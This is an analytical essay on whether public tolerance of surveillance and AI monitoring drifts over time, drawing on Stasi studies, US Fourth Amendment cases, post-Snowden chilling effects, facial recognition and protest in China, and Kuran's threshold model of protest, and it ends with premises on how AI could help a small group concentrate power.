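Comparing places with many and few informers could still be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) addresses this by comparing neighboring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The Stasi's county offices answered to district offices, and some districts recruited more heavily than others, so these counties could have similar people and economies but different numbers of informers. If they were otherwise alike, later differences between them should reflect the informers.

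The damage from Stasi surveillance lasted long after the Stasi had gone. After reunification, people in East German counties that had once had more informers trusted each other and institutions less. These counties also had lower incomes and higher unemployment.

Lower trust should make people warier of new monitoring. In Chen and Zhan's survey, people with more trust in political institutions tended to be more supportive of all four kinds of monitoring. In Britain, people who trusted the police more also tended to be more supportive of facial recognition. By that reasoning, East Germans should be less tolerant of monitoring than West Germans.

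The four-country survey found no clear difference in acceptance of facial recognition between the former East and West Germany. In the East, 40 percent of people accepted it, compared with 37 percent in the West. But only 172 respondents were from the East, so true acceptance there could be anywhere from about 5 points lower than in the West to 11 points higher. Respondents were aged 18 to 65, and someone who was 18 when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 was about 48 at the time of the survey. Many of the eastern respondents had therefore been children under the Stasi or were not yet born, and some had presumably moved there from the West.

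Germany's low overall acceptance of facial recognition is hard to explain by personal experience of surveillance. Steinacker and colleagues link the country's slow adoption of the technology to its two oppressive surveillance states, the Nazi regime and East Germany. Yet 15 percent of West Germans strongly opposed it, one of the highest shares of any region in the survey, and few of them could have lived under either regime as adults. They may have learned to be wary from history lessons and public debate. If so, what people learn about their country's history of surveillance may affect their tolerance more than whether they lived through it.

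A better test would be to survey people over 55 in the neighboring counties that Lichter and colleagues compared, and ask them which kinds of monitoring they would accept. If living under surveillance makes people wary of it, those from counties with more informers should accept less monitoring. If it makes them used to surveillance, they should accept more, even though they trust others less.

The Stasi's effects on people may also be a poor guide to the effects of AI monitoring. Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, argues that human informers do damage partly by betraying friends and relatives, trading secrets for favors and sometimes denouncing innocent people to settle a dispute. Software does none of this, and it gives people fewer signs that they are being watched.

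Xu tested the argument on more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Some read about surveillance by people on an issue that affected campus life, some about digital surveillance and some about neither. Reading about surveillance by people clearly lowered the students' trust in others and their belief in the regime's legitimacy. Reading about digital surveillance lowered trust only slightly and had no clear effect on that belief. Reading about either kind discouraged political participation.

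The result for trust was similar after a real event. After explosions in the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015, online surveillance and censorship in China increased tenfold. In a national survey of nearly 11,000 people, those interviewed just after the explosions were no less trusting of others than those interviewed just before.

The students reacted to a short text and the survey measured only the first reactions to the increase, so neither result shows what decades of digital surveillance would do. But if Xu is right, people who live under it may not become as distrustful as those who lived among the Stasi's informers. After reunification, East Germans could read their files and find out who had informed on them. People monitored by software may never learn of it, and would then have no bad experience to make them wary.

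## Do laws and emergencies make new monitoring permanent?

Courts and legislatures can set limits on monitoring that stay in place even if the public becomes more tolerant of it. But one of the main limits in the United States depends on how much privacy people expect. If monitoring lowers those expectations and judges loosen the limit to match, each expansion could help make the next one legal. A related worry is that governments may keep monitoring they introduced for an emergency.

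### A limit that depends on expectations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches. Courts used to ask mainly whether the police had physically intruded on someone's property. That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents had used a listening device without a warrant to overhear a man's calls from a public phone booth. He had closed the door, and people then regarded a closed booth as a place for private conversation. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents had violated the Fourth Amendment.

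Most courts now use a test that Justice John Marshall Harlan proposed in that case. Police conduct a search if they intrude on a person's actual expectation of privacy and society is prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. They usually need a warrant for a search. Otherwise, the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't restrict them unless they physically intrude on someone's property.

Critics call the test circular. *Privacy Nicks* recounts that in 1974 the legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam imagined a government announcing on television every half hour that it was watching everyone. Nobody could then expect privacy, so the test would protect nobody. Five years later, the Supreme Court considered a similar hypothetical and said that in such a case judges should ask what privacy people ought to have. That answer works for a sudden, obvious change, but judges may not notice a gradual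 one.

*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) shows how a legal protection could weaken as a technology spreads. Police pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to check whether someone was growing marijuana inside. The Court ruled that this was a search, partly because such cameras were not "in general public use." Justice John Paul Stevens objected that this protection would disappear as the cameras became common, which is when they would threaten privacy most. Anyone can now buy a heat-sensing camera that plugs into a phone.

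Monitoring can weaken legal privacy protections by lowering people's expectations of privacy, but only if judges follow those expectations. They seem to do so only loosely. According to the legal scholar Orin Kerr, most court opinions that applied the *Katz* test in 2012 did not mention whether the person actually expected privacy. Judges also don't usually measure what society considers reasonable. *The Role of Empirical Scholarship in Fourth Amendment Privacy Jurisprudence* (Scott-Hayward, Fradella and Eastwood, 2025) found that few courts relied on research about public expectations. Many judges distrust social science in general. In a 2017 hearing about election districts, Chief Justice John Roberts called the statistical evidence "sociological gobbledygook."

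Judges who don't consult surveys have to guess what monitoring people accept, and their guesses can drift as they get used to the same phones and cameras as everyone else. Tokson and Waldman (2021), in *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, describe two habits that make this worse. Judges treat norms they think are settled as permanent, and they often put off ruling on a new technology until its role in society becomes clear. While they wait, companies design products that encourage people to share data, and police put existing cameras to new uses. The norm that judges eventually find is then partly a result of the monitoring they are supposed to judge.

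In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location data. Police had obtained such data from Google after a robbery. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that new technology should not change what people "had reasonably thought they could withhold" from the government, according to CyberScoop. If judges compare each technology with what people expected before it arrived, later changes in expectations won't affect the outcome. But that comparison gets harder with time, because a judge in 2050 would have to work out what people expected before street cameras and might not remember that time.

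The Court could also abandon the *Katz* test. Only five of the nine justices signed Kagan's opinion. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but rejected the test because he finds no basis for it in the Constitution's text or history, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

### Before and after a famous ruling

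The other half of the circle, whether expectations follow the law, is easier to test. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The ruling surprised many lawyers and made the front pages. Two law professors had guessed when it would come, and they surveyed separate samples of Americans two weeks before it, one week after it, in 2015, and in 2016.

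The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where higher numbers mean people expected more privacy. About two-thirds of respondents got the questions about webcams and facial recognition.

| What the police do | June 2014, before *Riley* (700 people) | July 2014 (751 people) | 2015 (1,399 people) | 2016 (1,294 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search an arrested person's phone | 2.79 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.78 |
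| Search an arrested person's body or belongings | 2.31 | 2.41 | 2.34 | 2.40 |
| Switch on a laptop's webcam remotely | 4.03 | 4.02 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| Use facial recognition at a public sporting event | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.56 | 2.47 |
| Get someone's emails from an internet provider | not asked | 3.26 | 2.96 | 3.07 |
| Use footage from a camera in a public park | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.41 | 2.48 |
| Track a car by GPS | 3.53 | 3.54 | 3.56 | 3.50 |

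Expectations of privacy in phone searches rose by 0.21 points just after the ruling and returned to their earlier level within a year. Only people who had heard of the ruling, about 40 percent of the July sample, expected more privacy than before. The professors concluded that fears of circularity were unfounded, at least over a few years.

Their headline leaves out the other changes. Between 2014 and 2016, expectations of privacy fell by 0.20 points for facial recognition and 0.28 for webcams. The fall for facial recognition was about as large as the rise after *Riley*, and it had not gone away by the end of the study. The professors reported these changes but noted that they came too late, and went in the wrong direction, for *Riley* to have caused them. That is a good reason to ignore them when studying a ruling's effect, but it makes them more interesting as possible signs of norm drift.

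These falls are still weak evidence of drift. Given sampling error, the true fall for facial recognition could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.37 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the webcam result, but Edward Snowden's leaks, which began a year before the first survey, may have made people unusually protective of their privacy in 2014. The later fall would then be a return to normal. Few people knowingly experience a police officer switching on their webcam, so it is hard to see how people could have got used to it. Expectations about GPS tracking and phone location records did not change, although both technologies were familiar by then.

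*Riley* was also an unusual test because it gave people more privacy, while critics of *Katz* worry about people losing it. A ruling that let police search any phone might affect expectations differently, particularly if people then saw their friends' phones searched. And two years is too short to rule out a change that takes a generation.

### When most people are said to expect privacy

A 30-year comparison also counts against steady drift. *Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2025, Florida Law Review) found little evidence that court rulings or government actions shape what people consider reasonable. Slides from their 2024 talk give early figures, which may differ from the published ones. In 2023, 118 people recruited online rated 15 police methods from 0 (not at all intrusive) to 100 (extremely intrusive). Another team had collected ratings of the same methods in 1993.

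| Police method | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading someone's bank records | 71.6 | 86.4 |
| Recording someone's voiceprint | 48.2 | 70.8 |
| Searching through someone's garbage | 45.0 | 57.7 |
| Following a pedestrian in a police car | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| Questioning someone on the sidewalk for ten minutes | 69.5 | 46.4 |

People rated only one of the 15 methods, questioning on the sidewalk, as significantly less intrusive than in 1993. If three decades of growing monitoring had lowered people's standards, more ratings should have fallen. But the two groups of people may have differed in other ways, and most people never experience these methods, although many have seen questioning on the sidewalk in person or in the news. Jacobi and Jaeger think that court rulings or familiarity with the practice may explain the fall in its rating, so this result at least is compatible with a drift in standards.

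Hearing about other people's opinions had a clearer effect. In an experiment, the same 118 people read about police getting information from new technologies, and read that 23, 51, 74 or 89 percent of the public thought people had a reasonable expectation of privacy in that information. Those given any of the three majority figures were more likely to see a reasonable expectation of privacy themselves than those given the 23 percent figure. There was no clear difference between the 51 percent and 89 percent majorities.

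This seems to contradict Deutchman and colleagues, who found that people's own moral views hardly changed when they learned that an act was common. The two results are consistent if the participants took the question literally. Under the *Katz* test, an expectation of privacy is "reasonable" if society accepts it, so other people's views are relevant to the answer. Participants could change their answer and still dislike the police method as much as before.

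The effect may not last, either. At the end of the *Riley* survey, the professors told respondents about the ruling and asked about phone searches again. Among those who had not heard of it, the average answer rose from 2.83 to 3.67. That was four times the rise that the ruling itself produced in the public, perhaps because people tend to use a fact they have just read in a questionnaire.

Even so, others' opinions seem to matter outside legal questions. In an experiment with 746 people, Rader's *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (2023) found that beliefs about what others do and think influenced people's choices about using devices that can infer private information. If people overestimate how tolerant others are of monitoring, they could come to consider more of it reasonable than they otherwise would. A misleading poll could have the same effect. When companies that sell license-plate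 readers publicize surveys showing high support, they may reduce how much privacy people think they can reasonably expect.

### Death by a thousand cuts

Woodrow Hartzog, Evan Selinger and Johanna Gunawan argue in *Privacy Nicks* that American law helps people get used to surveillance even as privacy laws grow stronger. They distinguish "chops," which create an immediate and serious risk of harm, from "nicks," which don't. Using facial recognition to stalk someone is a chop, and using it to let shoppers skip the checkout is a nick. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

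1. Lawmakers and judges act against chops but mostly ignore nicks.
2. Nicks therefore accumulate.
3. People get used to the nicks, come to like them, or give up objecting.
4. Lawmakers and judges look to people's norms and expectations when they decide what counts as a chop.
5. Intrusions that would once have counted as chops therefore become legal, and the process continues from there.

There is good evidence that small intrusions escape the law in the United States. In 2021, for example, the Supreme Court tightened the rule that people must show a concrete harm before they can sue in federal court. But this is not true of every legal system. Sweden fined a municipality for using facial recognition in a classroom without requiring proof that the students had been harmed.

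Nicks can accumulate even if nobody's attitude changes. *Privacy Nicks* describes one way this can happen, drawn from the legal scholar Eugene Volokh. Suppose a council member thinks facial recognition is worth $20,000 to her town but not $500,000. She votes against a complete system at the higher price. Once the town has bought ordinary cameras for another reason, adding the software costs only $20,000, so she votes for it. Her opinion of facial recognition hasn't changed, but buying the cameras lowered the price of adding it. As AI lowers the cost of analysis, more towns with cameras will face this choice.

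The psychological step is the weakest. Hartzog and his co-authors cite experiments in which people came to like things they saw repeatedly, or to think of common things as normal. They concede that the ideal studies would follow people for years and that such studies are lacking. The research on cameras, workplaces and schools offers more evidence of resignation than of growing approval. But resignation may be enough for the argument to work. Someone who hates being tracked but assumes it happens everywhere doesn't expect privacy, so a judge who treats expectations as predictions could rule that they have no expectation of privacy to protect.

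That leaves the conclusion that the process has no natural end. The usual objection to slippery-slope arguments is that people notice where they are heading and stop. In 2023, *Privacy Nicks* said license-plate readers were on their way to being as widely accepted as security cameras, despite some resistance. The readers spread across the country, but in 2026 the public turned against them and several states imposed limits. The article also took the milder reaction to newer smart glasses as a sign that norms had shifted since Google Glass, but in 2026 those glasses met organized opposition in Britain. Still, it is harder to remove a technology than to oppose it, and most of the plate readers are still in place.

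Hartzog and his co-authors want lawmakers to ban the most dangerous practices, regulate how companies design their products, and consider harm to groups as well as individuals. Unlike the *Katz* test, a ban doesn't weaken when people come to expect less privacy, though a legislature can still repeal it if voters stop caring.

### How small steps could add up

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose monitoring runs from 0 (none) to 100 (total), and people initially tolerate a level of 20. They complain but don't resist when a new step exceeds their tolerance by up to *d* points, and the authorities always go exactly that far. People's tolerance then moves a fraction *a* of the way toward the new level of monitoring, so each step raises it by *a* × *d*.

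If *d* is 5 and *a* is 0.4, tolerance rises by 2 points per step.

| Step | New level of monitoring | Tolerance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20 |
| 1 | 25 | 22 |
| 2 | 27 | 24 |
| 10 | 43 | 40 |
| 20 | 63 | 60 |

At the start, people would have resisted any monitoring level above 25. After ten steps they live with a level of 43, although no step went more than 5 points beyond what they tolerated at the time.

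In this model, as long as people adapt at all, how much they adapt affects only how fast tolerance rises. If *a* is 0.1 instead of 0.4, tolerance reaches 40 after 40 steps instead of ten. If *a* is zero, monitoring stops at 25. Cheap AI could speed up the process without changing people's psychology, because the authorities could afford more steps per year.

Scandals can stop the rise. Suppose that one scandal occurs every ten steps on average and cuts tolerance in half. When tolerance is at 40, a scandal lowers it by 20 points, or an average of 2 points per step, which exactly cancels the usual rise. Below 40, tolerance tends to go up. Above 40, it tends to go down. In general, the balance point is

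*a* × *d* ÷ (*q* × *b*),

where *q* is the number of scandals per step and *b* is the share of tolerance that a scandal destroys. Here that is 2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 40.

If scandals become half as frequent, the balance point doubles to 80. That could happen if officials hide abuse better, or if monitoring expands twice as fast while reporters uncover scandals at the same rate. Laws that require police to log their searches lower the balance point by making abuse easier to find.

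This calculation assumes that the authorities reduce monitoring after a scandal. Suppose instead that tolerance falls from 40 to 20, but monitoring stays at 45 because people's objections fail. If people adapt as before, tolerance rises to 30, then 36, then 39.6, so after three rounds it is almost back to its level before the scandal. Whether the scandal has a lasting effect therefore depends on whether people get the monitoring removed while they are still angry.

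The model represents people's limit as a single number, but real people disagree, and what they tolerate depends on the setting. It also leaves out that people may learn from a scandal and become slower to adapt. The model is still useful for identifying what evidence each side needs. Those who fear drift need evidence that *a* is above zero over years rather than days, and those who trust the public to correct mistakes need evidence that scandals are frequent enough and lead to removal.

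### After the emergency

An emergency quickly makes people more tolerant of monitoring, so the authorities can expand it much more than usual at once. Afterwards, tolerance may fall back to its old level while the law remains in force.

In a Pew Research Center poll taken just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, 55 percent of Americans thought that the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 35 percent did not. By 2011 the answers had nearly reversed, to 40 and 54 percent. Congress had passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, giving investigators wider surveillance powers. Sixteen of its provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The government used one of the other two to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that program in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed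 it, and let the provision lapse in 2020.

The poll gives no sign that ten years of counterterrorism made Americans more willing to trade liberty for security, but it can't show that they stopped tolerating the new powers. Some people may have answered that no sacrifice was necessary because they had got used to the powers and no longer felt they were giving anything up, and others because they felt safer. Much of the law stayed because Congress voted to keep it, and the most criticized program ended only after a leak.

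During the COVID-19 pandemic, some scholars expected a more lasting change. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, argued that people who got used to health monitoring might come to accept government surveillance for other purposes, which would harm racial minorities most. The argument relied on psychological studies rather than surveys of how opinion changed during the pandemic.

Alsan and colleagues surveyed people in 15 countries during the pandemic. Many were willing to give up some rights for better public health, especially if they were at greater risk from the disease. Their willingness gradually declined as the pandemic went on and then leveled off, which suggests that people were responding to the danger more than getting used to the restrictions. But the surveys began after the pandemic had started, so they can't show whether willingness leveled off above its pre-pandemic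 level.

Unlike Alsan and colleagues, Gerdon and colleagues surveyed people before the pandemic as well as during its first months, asking Germans about sharing personal data. People became more accepting of a public body using health data to fight disease, but acceptance did not rise in the same way for other uses. The result fits Nissenbaum's theory and counts against the idea that accepting one kind of monitoring makes people accept monitoring in general, at least over a period of months. Researchers would need to ask the same questions again to find out whether German opinion has returned to its old level.

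Some of the monitoring did end. *Privacy Nicks* cites the writer Bianca Wylie's complaint in April 2022 that Canada was still running its COVID exposure app after most people had lost access to the tests it relied on. The government shut the app down that June. But an app's data may still be used after the app is shut down. Sundquist points out that American law did little to stop companies from selling information collected during the pandemic, or officials from using it in criminal and immigration cases.

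In May 2023, the French Parliament authorized a temporary "experiment" with software that analyzes camera footage at large events, in preparation for the 2024 Paris Olympics. The software could flag things such as abandoned bags and sudden crowd movements, but the law banned facial recognition. The experiment was to end on March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Games.

Before that date, an official evaluation found that the software worked well for some tasks and poorly for others. Parliament nevertheless voted to extend the experiment into 2027 as part of a law on public transport security. France's Constitutional Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the rest of the law. The government then included an extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

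The expiry date gave Parliament an occasion to reconsider, but a mixed evaluation did not persuade it to stop. The extension failed on a procedural point that the government could fix with another bill. None of this shows whether the French public had grown more tolerant. Finding out would have required asking people the same questions before and after the Games, ideally both in cities that used the software and in cities that did not.

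## Does monitoring weaken protest and dissent?

People can still protest against monitoring that a court or parliament has left in place, but the monitoring may make protest harder because it records who takes part. Fewer people might then openly oppose a government's cameras, even if as many dislike them as before.

### Ten people and a protest

Protests sometimes grow much faster than anyone expects. In September 1977 the CIA judged Iran to be an island of stability, and 16 months later a revolution drove out the Shah. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, had told close associates in spring 1978 that the Shah would survive. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains such surprises by preference falsification. People who dislike a government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so nobody knows how many would join a stronger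 one.

Suppose ten people dislike their government, and each will join a protest only once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 protests alone, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next, and so on until all ten are protesting. If the second person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still protests, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two people.

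| | Thresholds | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Second person is more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a survey would find almost no difference between the two groups. Everyone joins only if more than *L* people have thresholds of *L* or lower, for every whole number *L* from 0 to one less than the size of the group. The second group fails this condition at *L* = 1 because only one person has a threshold of 1 or lower.

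Kuran derives thresholds from two motives, which are to fit in and to be honest. A person's private view, *x*, runs from 0 (entirely for the government) to 1 (entirely for the opposition). *S* is the share of people they expect to side openly with the opposition. They will do so themselves if

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*).

*F* and *f* are the social benefits of openly backing the opposition and the government, respectively, and each grows with that side's support. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which increases as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The threshold is the value of *S* at which the two sides of the formula are equal. People ignore their own effect on the outcome because one more protester hardly changes it.

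In these terms, someone who comes to approve of monitoring has a lower *x*, while someone merely resigned to it may have the same *x* as before but expect a low *S*, so seeing a crowd could change what the resigned person does within hours.

### How monitoring could break the chain

Monitoring can weaken protest by making it riskier to be among the first to join. *COU 4*, a University of Rochester course page on mass uprisings, explains that protesting with a handful of others can get a person killed, while protesting with thousands carries little personal risk. Facial recognition makes it harder for the first few to stay anonymous. It could also make large crowds less safe, since police can go through the footage later and identify people one by one, although punishing them all would still take a lot of labor.

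Monitoring can also hide how many people object if it leads critics to keep quiet online and at work. Suppose each of the original ten people, with thresholds from 0 to 9, sees one fewer protester than there are, perhaps because a censor has deleted the first person's posts. The person with threshold 1 sees nobody protesting and stays at home. Again only one person protests, though this time nobody has become more cautious.

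People who are afraid to criticize their government also stop telling it what they think, a problem for rulers that political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. AI that reads private messages could reduce this problem. Officials might learn who is likely to protest second before that person's neighbors do. In the example, the police would need to frighten only one person in ten. Real crowds are harder to stop because many people have low thresholds and can replace one another.

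*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models how people weigh their wish to dissent against the risk of punishment. When the government sees everything, whether someone dissents depends on how bold they are and no longer on how much they want to dissent. Bold people defy the government and the rest censor themselves completely. Milder dissent, such as a joke or a vague complaint, would then become rarer, and people would lose one of the safer ways to find out what others think.

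But monitoring can also increase protest by making people angry. In the second group, only one person protests. If the new cameras outrage the third person, lowering their threshold from 2 to 1, the third person joins the first, the cautious second person follows, and all ten end up protesting. In this model, the effect of monitoring therefore depends on whom it frightens and whom it angers.

### Thunder and facial recognition in China

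In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China. They used news reports to identify 9,267 local incidents between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from companies that make facial recognition.

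Unrest led security agencies to buy more AI and more high-resolution cameras. When a prefecture (a region below the level of a province) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. A year after buying AI, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs.

This makes it hard to tell whether the software works. If police buy it where they expect trouble, places with a lot of facial recognition may have more unrest even if the software prevents some. Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which can affect whether people gather but isn't chosen by the police. They used a statistical procedure to pick out the weather conditions that best predicted local unrest, mostly on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Thunder was among the best predictors. They then checked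 whether such weather led to less unrest in prefectures whose security agencies had already bought more AI.

A one-standard-deviation increase in the AI that agencies had bought cut the weather's effect on the number of incidents by about a quarter. For example, a stormy season that would normally have added eight incidents would add six. Where agencies had also bought cameras, a similar increase in AI and cameras combined cut the effect in half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, which suggests that analyzing the footage matters more than collecting it.

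AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, did not clearly reduce unrest. This suggests that the result isn't just due to richer or better-run prefectures buying more AI and also having calmer residents. The weather did not have a different effect in prefectures with more past unrest, and the result held after accounting for police hiring.

Although the weather was random, the purchases of facial recognition were not. A police force that buys it after a protest may also detain the organizers or pay off the people with a grievance, and contract records don't show all of this. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The estimate also covers only the unrest associated with certain weather, so it doesn't mean that facial recognition prevented a quarter of all protests in China.

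The study doesn't show why unrest fell, either. The police may have caught the people who would have protested first, or people may have stayed at home because they feared being caught. Both could happen without anyone becoming more tolerant of the government or its cameras.

The purchases also affected other places. Two years after winning their first security contract in a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest, companies had produced about 49 percent more software products, including some for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression in one Chinese city may therefore improve the tools available to police elsewhere.

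### What people stopped reading after Snowden

Dissent often starts with reading, and people can avoid a topic without anyone noticing. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, looked for this avoidance by comparing visits to Wikipedia before and after Edward Snowden's leaks of June 2013. He chose 48 articles that matched the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism keywords, including "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack." People viewed these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014.

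The method, an interrupted time series, fits one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. A gap between the lines at the time of the leaks indicates a sudden change, and a difference in slope indicates a lasting one. Monthly views dropped by 995,085, or more than 30 percent.

Part of that came from two wars in Gaza, in November 2012 and July 2014, when views of the article on Hamas soared and distorted both trend lines. Without that article, the sudden drop was just under 25 percent, and the trend reversed from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. With the article included, the trend did not clearly change, so the evidence for a lasting effect depends on leaving it out.

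Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also dropped by 15 percent in June 2013, so the leaks could account for about 10 points of the drop in views of the terrorism articles. Penney then compared 30 of the most sensitive terrorism articles with articles on less sensitive subjects. The figures in the second column are adjusted for the tendency of one month's views to resemble the previous month's.

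| Articles | Sudden drop | Sudden drop, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 26% | 25% |
| Domestic security agencies | 19% | 7% |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges and ports | 2% | not reported |

The gap between terrorism and security agencies is 7 points before the correction and 18 after, so the estimated size of the chilling effect depends heavily on the statistical method. The drops for security agencies and infrastructure could both be due to chance.

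The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but points out that the study counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all devices, so they could keep rising while desktop views of the terrorism articles fell. The comparison with articles on other subjects partly answers this, because a move to phones should have affected those articles too, and their trends did not clearly change in June 2013.

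Google searches show a smaller effect. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5 percent after the leaks. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's comment on the work, calls it a "wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. It accepts that there was a small, definite change in the United States but not in other countries. Some people may have switched to a different search engine.

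Survey responses are consistent with a modest effect. Schneier on Security's *Survey of Americans' Privacy Habits Post-Snowden* (2015) quotes a Pew survey in which 13 percent of those who knew of the surveillance programs, or about 11 percent of all adults, said they had avoided certain terms online. Of those who knew, 14 percent said they now spoke more in person instead of online or by phone.

### Who goes quiet?

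Web traffic can't show what readers were thinking, but an experiment can at least compare people who have just heard about surveillance with people who haven't. In a study of 255 people published in 2016, the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online. Stoycheff then showed all of them a made-up Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State, and asked how willing they would be to comment on the post or share it and what they thought other Americans believed.

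The reminder of surveillance made people less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority, particularly if they considered the surveillance necessary. This suggests that accepting surveillance does not make it harmless. The people who keep unpopular opinions to themselves may be those who approve of being monitored, and who are therefore unlikely to complain about it.

The participants only said what they would do about an invented post, just after a reminder that few people get in ordinary life. The sample was also small for a result that depends on the reminder, feeling outnumbered, and approving of surveillance in combination. Related experiments have had mixed results. Xu's Chinese students became less willing to take part in politics after reading about digital surveillance. But according to Penney, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert found little sign that the risk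 of embarrassing exposure online made people conform. Their experiment was about reputation rather than the government, and the participants had some choice over whether to be exposed.

### Does the silence wear off?

If people speak less freely because surveillance is new and alarming, they should speak up again as they get used to it. But they may also form a habit of avoiding certain subjects and keep saying less even after they feel better. Data from after the Snowden revelations give some support to both explanations.

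Sören Preibusch studied data from May 2013 to January 2014 on Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity. People took more interest in privacy just after the leaks, but Penney reports that the change "faded quickly." In Penney's own data, which cover 14 months after the leaks, views of the terrorism articles kept falling.

These findings can both be right because they concern different behavior. Not reading about dirty bombs takes no effort, unlike installing Tor. In the Pew survey, 54 percent thought it would be difficult to find tools to protect their privacy, and only 2 percent had started using anonymity software such as Tor. People could easily have lost interest in protecting themselves while continuing to avoid a few subjects.

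Among the Finnish volunteers and the monitored American pupils, too, getting used to monitoring went together with hiding from it.

Penney doubts that fear of prosecution can fully explain the drop in views, because there was little evidence of anyone being punished for reading Wikipedia. Harvard Magazine reports that self-censorship is the better explanation. Self-censorship could plausibly become a habit, since people who avoid a subject never find out that reading about it would have been safe. But the page views are totals, so they can't show whether the same people were still avoiding the articles a year later.

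A longer series might have settled the question, but Wikipedia's combined figures for phones and computers go back only to 2015. Researchers could instead follow people through a change in monitoring, such as a new employer's software or a city's decision to switch off its cameras. Fear should fade when the monitoring stops, but a habit of avoiding a subject should continue, and people might no longer be able to say why they avoid it.

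Such a habit would also slow changes in other norms. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Harvard Magazine that same-sex marriage became acceptable in steps, first among a few people who broke the rules in private, then in a counterculture, then in the cities. If monitoring had exposed or deterred those first few people, the later steps might not have followed.

### Crowds under the cameras

People still protest in heavily monitored places. In November 2022, after a deadly apartment fire in Ürümqi, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the government's COVID restrictions. Many held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for censors to search for. The police later traced some of the protesters through their phones and cameras, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

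In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that banned Pride marches and let the police use facial recognition to identify anyone who attended. Attendees could be fined up to about €500. Budapest's march went ahead in June with perhaps 100,000 people or more, far more than in earlier years, and the police later said they would not penalize participants. Identifying that many people might have been cheap, but fining them all would have been slow and politically damaging.

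The ban probably angered some people and so lowered their thresholds for joining. The march also had a date, a route and the mayor's support, so each person could expect a crowd before deciding whether to go. Monitoring is less of a deterrent to a protest like that than to one that must begin with a few strangers. These cases show that protest can survive monitoring, but they don't show how many protests never started, so they don't contradict the evidence from China that facial recognition reduces unrest.

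In 2026, Americans campaigned against license-plate readers in towns where the readers could record them driving to meetings. They ran little risk of punishment for campaigning, and they often won.

Protesters also have cameras. In 2020 the Minneapolis police described George Floyd's death as a "medical incident" before a teenager's video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. In January 2026 federal agents in the same city shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse who had been filming them. Officials said Pretti had approached the agents with a gun, but bystanders' videos showed a phone in his hand. Large protests followed both deaths. In Kuran's terms, such videos can anger people enough to lower their thresholds for joining a protest, and footage of the protests then shows everyone else how many have already joined.

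The same footage can help the police identify the people in it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the FBI traced many participants through videos that they or their companions had posted online.

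## Would public tolerance make it easier to seize power with AI?

Most governments that monitor protesters aren't trying to abolish elections, but the same tools would help someone who was. The wider worry is a concentration of power, in which a small group gains control over decisions that others could previously check. The argument that public tolerance of monitoring would help such a group has five premises:

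1. People who seize power, or hold on to it, have needed many others to cooperate.
2. AI could do much of the work for which they needed those people.
3. Once soldiers and officials can no longer stop a takeover by refusing to help, organized public resistance matters more.
4. Monitoring makes it harder for the public to organize.
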